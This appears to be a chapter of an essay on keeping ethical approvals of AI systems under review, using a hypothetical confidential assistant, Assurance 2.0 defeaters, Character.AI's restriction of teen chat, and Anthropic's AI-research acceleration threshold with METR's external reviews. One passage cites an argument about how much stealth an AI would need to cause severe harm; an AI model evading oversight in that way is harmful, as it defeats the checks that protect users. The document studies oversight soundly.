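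The review is a few years old and covers only safety cases, but its main finding still applies to the table of six defeaters, as the August trial shows. A seventh row about new research on alternatives would help next time, but the table would still not cover other kinds of change.

The team can record this weakness as a defeater against the side claim: "Something has changed that the listed signals would not detect, and it gives somebody a good reason to object." Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar example of an electrician's light, in which the critic's defeater points to a side claim that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are the only things to consider.

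Nobody can permanently refute the assistant's version of this defeater, and the top claim stays unsupported as long as the team leaves it unsettled. The best option is to accept it as a residual risk, with a written justification that expires on the date of the next scheduled review. If the review doesn't happen, the defeater becomes active and the approval automatically loses its support. The expiry date is an extension of Assurance 2.0, not established practice.

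A company could reduce this to copying out the same justification every six months. Gohar and colleagues describe a related abuse, "defeater hacking", in which a team picks harmless doubts to make its case look robust. The review therefore needs definite tasks, and the most important is to check whether every assumption and every answer given at the hearings is still true. The team in the example finds the August trial this way.

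A checklist can reveal other gaps. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published doubts into seven categories, including faulty evidence, changes in context and deliberate attack. None of the assistant's six defeaters is about deliberate attack, and a team that had noticed this might have thought of imitation apps earlier. But the taxonomy is based on only ten papers, all about physical systems, and has no category for a change in values. Gohar and colleagues also warn that fixed categories can discourage people from thinking of new kinds of doubt.

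Language models can suggest doubts too. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system and one for a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the human experts' doubts and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five useful new doubts for the drone, including an attack by birds. The doubts it missed tended to be about an assumption within the claim, such as whether engineers were monitoring the right signal. "Any alert would stop people from confiding" is an assumption of that kind. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so a team should ask one for doubts, but it should not rely on this result to predict what today's models miss.

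Outsiders are particularly good at questioning assumptions that insiders share. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The external reviewers pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. For the assistant, the outsiders should include bereaved families and helpline staff, who have more reason than the company to look for alternatives.

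The team can also rehearse a year of invented events before it approves the rule. In this example, a rehearsal would have shown that a law in another state could make the notice out of date. But a rehearsal can only cover events that somebody on the team can imagine.

The longer the interval between reviews, the longer an unlisted change can go unnoticed. If such changes are equally likely at any time and reviewers always recognise them, a review every six months leaves them undetected for three months on average. The August trial went unnoticed for five months because it came soon after the July review. Monthly reviews would reduce the average to about two weeks, but the external review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months. A company could have its own staff reread the assumptions every month and bring in outsiders once a year.

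## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed, and what should follow?

When a signal crosses its threshold, the rules of Assurance 2.0 determine the status of each claim, but not what to do with a system already in use. In the invented year above, the confidentiality doubt was active for five weeks, and the company had to decide whether to keep the assistant running in the meantime. The table lists five possible responses to an ordinary defeater.

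| Response | Status of the original claim | What the company has to justify | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the use | Unsupported until somebody settles the doubt | That users lose less from the suspension than from the suspected harm | Stops |
| Restrict it to some places or users | Unsupported as first worded; a narrower claim can be true | That the doubt doesn't apply to the remaining users, and that the company can keep the others out | Continues for the remaining users |
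| Change the rule and argue afresh | Unsupported, and retired | A complete case for the new rule, with new hearings | Resumes under the new rule once its case succeeds |
| Refute the defeater | True again | That the evidence answers the doubt somebody actually raised | Continues |
| Accept the doubt as a residual risk | True again | How likely and how bad the problem is, who bears it, and whether they could reasonably object | Continues |

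### Can use continue while a claim is unsupported?

If the company strictly applied Loba and colleagues' rule against running a system with an invalid argument, it would have to switch off the assistant whenever a credible doubt appeared, even if doing so did users in danger more harm than good. But if it kept the assistant running until somebody proved harm, the approval would mean very little.

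The company could treat continued use as a separate, limited claim, such as "It is acceptable to keep running the assistant until 18 November while engineers investigate the suspected leak." This is a proposal, not established practice. The company would have to show that stopping would do more harm than continuing for those weeks. It should also warn users about the suspected leak and take simple precautions, such as hiding chat history by default. If the engineers have not resolved the question by that date, the company would suspend the assistant unless someone outside the company agreed to an extension.

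Some uses should stop at once. An interim claim can't make an unlawful use lawful. It would also be hard to defend if the suspected harm were severe and irreversible and users could easily do without the system.

### Character.AI restricts a use

Character.AI, the chatbot service in the *Garcia* lawsuit, restricted minors' use of its chatbots in 2025, before any jury had reached a verdict in the case. On 29 October it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its AI characters by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* adds that the company would first limit these users to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. Australia's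 online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as applying from 25 November.

According to Neowin, the company acted after feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Nolan puts more emphasis on several lawsuits that accused the company of endangering children. Both accounts could be true, and we can't tell from either which signal was decisive.

In the terms used here, the company gave up the claim that open-ended chat was acceptable for teenagers and kept the claim for adults. The narrower claim depends on a new subclaim, that the company can tell who is under 18. It planned to do this with its own age-estimation model and outside tools. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the move, but that it also raised questions about the age checks and wider harms from chatbots.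 The concern about wider harms is harder to answer, because if the danger is that lonely people become dependent on a character, adults face it too.

A restriction can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warns that some young users may be at risk of self-harm when they lose their chatbots, and asks the state to issue a public service announcement. The gradual reduction in chat time was a sensible response to that danger. The company behind the hypothetical assistant would need a similar plan before withdrawing from a country, since some of its users may have nobody else they feel able to confide in.

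Character.AI also promised to launch and fund an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab, according to K-12 Dive. The lab could still be useful with company funding, but that funding raises the question of who should judge the company's products.

### A company's reading and an outsider's

Barrett and colleagues expect executives, who may have little technical background, to decide whether to deploy an AI system or stop using it. They also think developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. Developers still have to be involved because they have the data and can respond within hours. The danger is that the people who stand to lose if a threshold has been crossed also decide whether it has been.

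One example is a recent dispute about a safety threshold at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The threshold, which is part of Anthropic's policy, concerns AI that greatly accelerates AI research. Anthropic meets it, roughly, if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated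 from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it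 had observed from current models.

The August statement was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. METR's main analysis of the later data put the acceleration at 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With that much uncertainty, it matters little whether the best estimate is above or below 2. An ethics team should likewise publish the range with the reading, especially when the reading is close to the threshold.

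### How independent is an outside assessor?

METR controlled the conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR on points they can't check. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

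The terms of a review can be even more restrictive. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

A less obvious problem is that a company's own judgement can determine whether an outside check is compulsory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a full external review if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the research threshold. A company that wrongly decides it is below the threshold therefore also avoids the compulsory check on that decision. As a partial remedy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company,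 can request a review at any time. METR's assessment also went ahead before Anthropic had declared the threshold met. For ethical approvals, it would be better to require an outside opinion whenever a reading comes close to the threshold, whatever the company concludes.

Unlike METR, regulators can demand documents and order a company to stop, but they usually judge only whether a use is lawful. Affected people are best placed to say whether a burden is tolerable. Porter and colleagues intend them to help validate a PRAISE case as well as fill it in, and it would be odd to consult them about the approval and then leave them out when it is in doubt. But they can't inspect a company's logs, and a bereaved parent may disagree completely with a user who values secrecy.

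Dividing the work therefore makes sense. For the assistant, engineers could report the unanswered calls and an outside assessor could check the method. Users, families and helpline staff could then judge whether that many failures are tolerable. Any of these groups should be able to open a review, and closing one should require a signature from someone who doesn't answer to the company's executives.

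### When a threshold moves

A company can also avoid crossing a threshold by changing it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment concerned safety rather than ethical acceptability, but a company could revise an ethical threshold for similar reasons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. The current version of the policy still promises a delay in some situations, such as when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor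 is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the policy was always open to revision. In earlier versions, the company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

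In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

The collective action argument is serious, because a pause that hands the lead to a less careful company may protect nobody. It is weaker as a reason to revise a commitment, because Anthropic already had competitors when it published its first policy in 2023. A promise to stop regardless of competitors is only worth making if the company will keep it when competitors don't stop. Anthropic could have foreseen that situation in 2023, so anything it has learned since is about how likely the situation was.

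### Learning or evasion?

Thresholds sometimes have to change because the first ones are often guesses. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. This is a plausible lesson from experience, but the change also made the company's work easier.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects leading developers to modify any threshold they cross if crossing it seems harmless. He wouldn't forbid this, because a company that can never loosen its rules will never adopt strict ones. But he thinks modifying a threshold should require a much stronger justification when a company is about to cross it, and that companies should make some real sacrifices to keep a rule even if they have come to think it is silly.

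Three tests, offered here as a proposal, would help outsiders tell learning from evasion:

- Did the company publish its reasons before the crossing, or at least before it knew the reading?
- Did somebody outside the company, with no stake in the result, sign the change?
- Does the record keep the old value, so that anyone can see what it would have triggered?

Anthropic's February change does fairly well on the first test, because the company explained its reasons before the situation it feared had arisen. It does less well on the second, because under the current policy the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust but doesn't need outside approval. On the third, Anthropic publishes a changelog, and readers can compare the full texts.

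The research threshold is a harder case. In February, Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The company revised the definition in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers. Under the July version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The timing invites suspicion, but Anthropic published its reasoning, admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and announced four months later that it had met the revised version.

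Whether revisions loosen or tighten a threshold also helps show why a company made them. If every revision loosens it, the company is probably not just learning more about the danger. Between February and July, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz worries that the new wording considers only whether AI can replace scarce experts. But the new wording also includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old wording concerned damage far beyond it. The revision loosened the threshold in one respect and tightened it in another, as one would expect if a company were trying to describe a danger more accurately.

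For the hypothetical assistant, the most useful question is whether the new evidence shows a fault in the measurement or a change in the harm. Suppose the team discovers that its test phone drops one call in 30 before it reaches a helpline. The share of failed calls then rises from one in 20 to about one in 12, and a threshold of four would produce a false alarm about every three months instead of every 14 months. The team could reasonably repair the phone or adjust the threshold. But if the helplines themselves have started to miss one call in 12, raising the threshold would hide the decline that the threshold was meant to detect.

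### Triggers that are too easy to pull

If the company had to suspend the assistant whenever a claim was unsupported, anyone who could raise a plausible doubt could switch it off for weeks. The October complaints in the worked example came from honest users of an imitation app. A dozen campaigners could deliberately produce similar complaints, with different wording and forged screenshots.

Under the table of six defeaters, any change to a passage of guidance that the company's lawyers rely on immediately raises a doubt. A hostile government that wanted to know which users had confided that they were gay could therefore reword its guidance every month and keep the assistant's legality permanently in question.

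The higher threshold for suspension and the separate claim for each country already limit the danger. Anyone who repeats a refuted doubt should also have to bring new evidence. If the company stops because a government orders it to, it should record that reason, so that nobody later takes the withdrawal as proof that the rule was wrong.

These precautions also make things harder for people with a real grievance. Three people whose partners have read their conversations, and who complain with a charity's help, look a lot like a small campaign. The team should judge their evidence, not how they came to complain. It should also investigate quickly. A slow inquiry could leave those three people exposed for weeks, or leave other users without help for weeks if the company has suspended the assistant over a false alarm.
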